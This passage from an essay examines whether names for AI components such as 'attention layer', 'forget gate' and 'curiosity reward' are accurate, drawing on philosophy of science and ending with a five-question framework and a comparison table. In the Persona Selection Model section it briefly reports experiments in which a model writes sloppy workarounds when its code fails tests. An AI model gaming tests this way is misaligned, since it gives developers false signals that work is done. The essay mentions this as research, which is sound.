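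A reward for prediction error doesn't meet this standard for the name "curiosity", because it is only a number that the training procedure uses. A trained agent might meet the standard if some of its activations tracked familiarity and steered the agent towards new places. Those activations would do part of what curiosity does in an animal, whatever reward the designers had used in training.

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject all psychological claims about parts. They argue that words like "decide" and "attend" make sense only for a whole person or animal, because we apply them based on what the whole creature does. In their view, saying that your brain decides is like saying that your legs go for a walk, when in both cases you are the one who does it. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after the philosophical study of parts and wholes. In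 a review of Figdor's book, Smortchkova describes a similar worry that applying psychological concepts to plants and neurons may be a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

If Bennett and Hacker are right, no experiment could show that a layer attends, because the statement wouldn't make sense. Figdor answers that scientists are still discovering which things these words apply to, so ordinary usage can't settle the question beforehand. People once assumed that only humans could do many things we now see animals do. But a defender of Bennett and Hacker can reply that a scientist who says a neuron "decides" has given the word a new meaning.

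This reply leads to the Technical View, which Figdor's *The Technical View, and Summing Up* treats as the strongest alternative to her own position. On this view, the scientists' statements are literally true, but the words refer to something different from what they refer to when applied to people. Figdor says its defenders need a principled way to separate the two meanings without assuming the conclusion.

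That is hard to do for a fruit fly's decisions, which have no written specification, but much easier for a designed component. The formula for attention completely defines the term's technical meaning, and researchers can compare that meaning with what they know about attention in people. The Technical View therefore suits "attention layer" well, even if Figdor is right about flies.

Other critics think Figdor reads too much into biologists' words. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most of these uses extend the words' existing senses, possibly ones that refer only to behaviour. In that sense, saying that a plant "wants" light would be true but would tell us only how the plant grows. A review of *Pieces of Mind* objects that emphasising similarity may hide as much as it reveals.

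Figdor's standard is also hard to apply because almost any two things can be described as doing the same job if the description is vague enough. An attention layer and a person both give some inputs more influence than others, but so does a teacher's spreadsheet that counts the final exam double. Someone who says that a component's name is justified should specify the job in advance, in enough detail that the component could fail to do it.

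### The name as a guess that guides research

A name may also be useful before anyone knows whether it is accurate. In *Metaphor and theory change*, Boyd (1979) argues that some metaphors, which he calls theory-constitutive, help scientists develop theories, even in relatively mature sciences. Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) explain that these metaphors express explanations that scientists can't yet state literally. Boyd sees them as one of the tools scientists use to fit their language to the causes at work in the world.

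In 1967, for example, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared a psychologist studying the mind with someone trying to discover how a computer has been programmed, in a remark that Floridi and Nobre quote. No one could list the mind's "routines" at the time, so the comparison gave psychologists something to look for.

A borrowed name can turn out to refer to nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", the term for a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) uses Boyd's account to explain how this can happen. A metaphor gives a term some meaning from the start, which limits what the term could refer to. If nothing fits that meaning, the term fails to refer. So a researcher who uses a metaphor as a hypothesis should be able to say what they would have to find for the term to fit, and what would make them give it up.

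Boyd's argument is a weak defence of the name "attention layer", because engineers can already describe the operation literally, but it works better for learned parts. For example, the comparison between part of Claude's activations and the brain's global workspace prompted researchers to test those activations for the sudden switches that global workspace theory predicts. Someone who knew them only as "the J-space" would have had less reason to try that experiment.

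Some researchers now defend applying human concepts to whole models in a similar way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users interact with something roughly like a character in a story, so Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about its psychology in human terms. Anthropic also suggests that it may sometimes be practical to reason about models as if they had emotions, even if they don't feel them as people do. Its experiments suggest that a model might write fewer sloppy workarounds in its code if training taught it not to associate failing software tests with desperation. Researchers could test this by training two versions of a model and comparing their code.

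This is a reasonable defence of talking about the Assistant's fear or calm, but it doesn't justify naming the model's parts after those emotions, just as a character's fear in a novel is no reason to call a page afraid.

Hullman discusses earlier versions of this argument. In 1983 McCarthy defended mental terms for machines when nothing else would express the point as conveniently. The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks people can't interact with a language model in any interesting way without treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Hullman accepts that this can help but doubts that people notice when they slip from "as if" to believing it. There is little risk when a programmer imagines a program's "state of mind" to find a bug, but much more when a suicidal person assumes that a chatbot understands their situation.

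A name can also outlast the hypothesis behind it. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI researchers have a history of confusing the things they build with theories of cognition, or even with minds. Once thousands of papers use a word, researchers will keep using it despite evidence against what it suggests. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio linked attention weights with "importance" in 2014, but large-scale tests did not challenge this link until five years later. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing a test along with the name, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads.

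### Five questions about a name

Reasons for using a word are easy to confuse with each other. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines why institutions keep using phrases like "trustworthy AI" and distinguishes ontological arguments, about what AI is, from legal, communicative and psychological ones. A name for a component might similarly be convenient without being accurate. These five questions keep the two apart:

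1. Is the operation stated along with the name?
2. What would a reader infer from the name?
3. Which of these inferences has someone checked, and what did they find?
4. Is there a plainer name that doesn't assume an answer of its own?
5. Who will read it?

McDermott's argument motivates the first question. LeDoux's experience shows why a stated definition isn't enough without the second. The third applies Mary Hesse's distinction between shared, unshared and unknown properties. The fourth must cover plain names too, because "fake reasoning" can mislead as much as "reasoning". The last matters because an engineer can look up a formula that a patient or judge may never see.

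| Question | Attention | Forget gate | Curiosity reward | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A weighted average with new weights for every input | Multiplies stored values by numbers from 0 to 1 | Varies: prediction error in some systems, a fall in error in others | A token that receives a large share of the weight |
| What the name suggests | High weights mark what matters, and something may be aware of it | A high value means more forgetting | The agent looks for things it can learn, even after training | The token only absorbs surplus weight |
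| What checks show | Tokens do compete for weight, but a high weight is an unreliable sign of importance; the formula can't settle awareness | A high value means less forgetting | An error reward can hold an agent at random noise; the trained agent needs its own test | Often true of start markers, but some models depend on them, and other sinks may carry information |
| Plainer name | Data-dependent weighted average | Keep gate | Prediction-error bonus or learning-progress bonus | High-weight token |
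| Likely readers | Researchers, and anyone who sees an attention map | Mostly programmers and students | Researchers and readers of science news | Mostly researchers |

The case for a new name is strongest for "curiosity reward", because the term covers formulas that can lead to opposite behaviour. If a paper uses "prediction-error bonus" instead, readers know which formula it refers to and can see that random noise may be a problem. They are also less likely to assume that the finished agent is curious. Designers often write a new formula anyway, so they can give it a new name without confusing anyone.

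The name "forget gate" has the most obvious fault, since a gate value of 1 means "keep", but this fault is also the easiest to correct. Programmers and students can learn what the value means from one sentence. Renaming the gate in every textbook and software library would probably cause more confusion than it removed.

It makes sense to keep the name "attention" for the layer but not for weights shown to people outside the field. Engineers who build an attention layer have the formula and know the term, so a new name would gain them little. A doctor who sees "insulin" highlighted on a map of the weights over a patient's notes doesn't have the formula or know the term. "Averaging weights" would be a better label for that map, with a note that a high weight doesn't show that the word affected the diagnosis.

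The name "attention sink" can stay for now. It describes where the weight goes, and most of its readers can measure what the token contributes. "High-weight token" would involve fewer assumptions, but it would also cover tokens that receive a high weight because their content matters.
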